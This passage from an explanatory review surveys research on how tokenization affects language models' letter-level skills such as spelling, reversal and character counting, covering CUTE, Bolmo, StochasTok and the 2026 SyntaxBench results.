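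Cosma and colleagues also tested models on real sentences from Wikipedia, using the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has the same scheme as GPT-3's. The basic 10-million-parameter model never learned the letters in its tokens during the run. Adding a small component that gave the model information about each token's letters helped considerably. In the artificial language with 8,192 words, a 10-million-parameter model with this component began to succeed after 77,000 steps, about as soon as a 150-million-parameter model without it.

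### Whether access to letters is enough

The models that did well on inverse spelling were much worse at changing the letters in a word. Edman and colleagues asked them to insert, delete, replace and swap letters in a word, and words in a sentence. The largest gap was for insertion, where Command-R+ scored 72.8 points lower with letters than with words. So the models understood the instructions and could spell the words, but often couldn't apply the instructions to the letters. CUTE doesn't include reversal. Edman and colleagues left out harder kinds of reordering because the models were already poor at swapping.

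Later results show that reading individual characters is not enough for a model to do well on CUTE. Edman and colleagues had assumed that such models would do well, but had no suitable ones to test. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested EvaByte, TFree-Hat and BLT, three models that other developers had trained from scratch on bytes. They scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, below the 56.9% of Olmo 3, a model of similar size that reads ordinary tokens. Olmo 3 had probably trained on more text, which may have made up for not reading individual characters.

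Bolmo is a version of Olmo 3 that Minixhofer and colleagues converted to read and write bytes instead of tokens. It scored 78.6% on the CUTE test, nearly 22 points above the original, but most of this gain came from the further training involved in the conversion. The training data included exercises in spelling, reversing and altering words, with no words in common with CUTE. When the researchers gave the ordinary Olmo 3 the same amount of further training on the same data, it reached 72.9%, which leaves about 6 points for the change from tokens to bytes.

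The exercises made up only about 0.04% of the data, but without them the byte-level models did not learn these skills during the short training run. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that longer training or more varied text could also have worked. They report no separate score for reversal, although the exercises included it.

Another approach keeps ordinary tokens but varies how words are split into them. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) tokenized text as usual, then picked tokens at random and split each into two smaller ones from the same vocabulary. The training text might then contain "example" sometimes as one token and sometimes as "exam" and "ple", which gives the model evidence about what the longer token contains.

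Sims and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters on text with random token splits, then fine-tuned it on questions such as which of four words contains the most n's. It quickly reached near-perfect accuracy. The same model trained on standard tokens did not reach high accuracy, and one trained with BPE-dropout, an older method of varying the splits, scored in between. A model that had already had 30,000 ordinary training steps needed only 2,000 more with random splits to get the benefit. They also report a large improvement on CUTE. However, their own letter questions don't include reversal, and fine-tuning gave these models far more practice than GPT-3 got from examples in a prompt.

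Much of this supports the 2020 prediction that small models could match GPT-3 on letter puzzles if they received characters or words split in varied ways. The small T5 model that reversed 97% of unfamiliar strings, Cosma and colleagues' 10-million-parameter model and the StochasTok models all learned letter skills, though they were far smaller than GPT-3. But the prediction underestimated the need for practice. These models all practised the tasks, and the byte-level models that scored below Olmo 3 show that reading characters doesn't guarantee skill in manipulating them.

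The same forecast included smoother curves. This part remains largely untested, because none of these experiments compares letter-reading and token-reading models across many sizes on one of GPT-3's puzzles. The closest evidence, from Sims and colleagues, points the other way. When they taught small models to add long numbers, the model with standard tokens improved slowly and steadily, while the models with single characters or random splits rose sharply to near-perfect accuracy. Those curves show accuracy over training time rather than model size, so they are only modest evidence against the forecast.

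### What remained hard in October 2026

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3.6-27B, three sizes of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-R1-32B, Nemotron-Cascade-2, Gemma4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the larger models scored at least 90% on counting characters, checking for a letter, finding the longest string and recognizing palindromes. Character-counting scores in the Qwen3.5 family rose with size, from 69.8% at 2 billion parameters to 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

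Recognizing palindromes is the closest of these tasks to reversal, because it means comparing a string with its reverse. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. Answering yes or no is much easier than writing out a reversed word, and a model may have memorized that "level" is a palindrome.

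Tokenization still affected the results. Random strings were easier than English words in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. Larni and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which averaged 3.2 characters per token for English but only 1.9 for random letters. A reversed word probably also splits into smaller tokens than the original word, which would make its letters easier to read. If so, tokens hiding the letters is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3's failure on reversed words than it first seems.

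Two tasks remained difficult. In one, models had to calculate the edit distance between two strings. GPT-OSS-20B got 89.0% right with four examples, while no other model got more than 43.0%. In the other, models had to extract the text between two given character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. GPT-OSS-20B was again the best, with 6.75%, and most others scored zero or close to it. Larni and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to keep an exact count over a long stretch of text, and advise developers to use ordinary code for both tasks. They did not test closed models or any with more than 32 billion parameters, so these scores do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.
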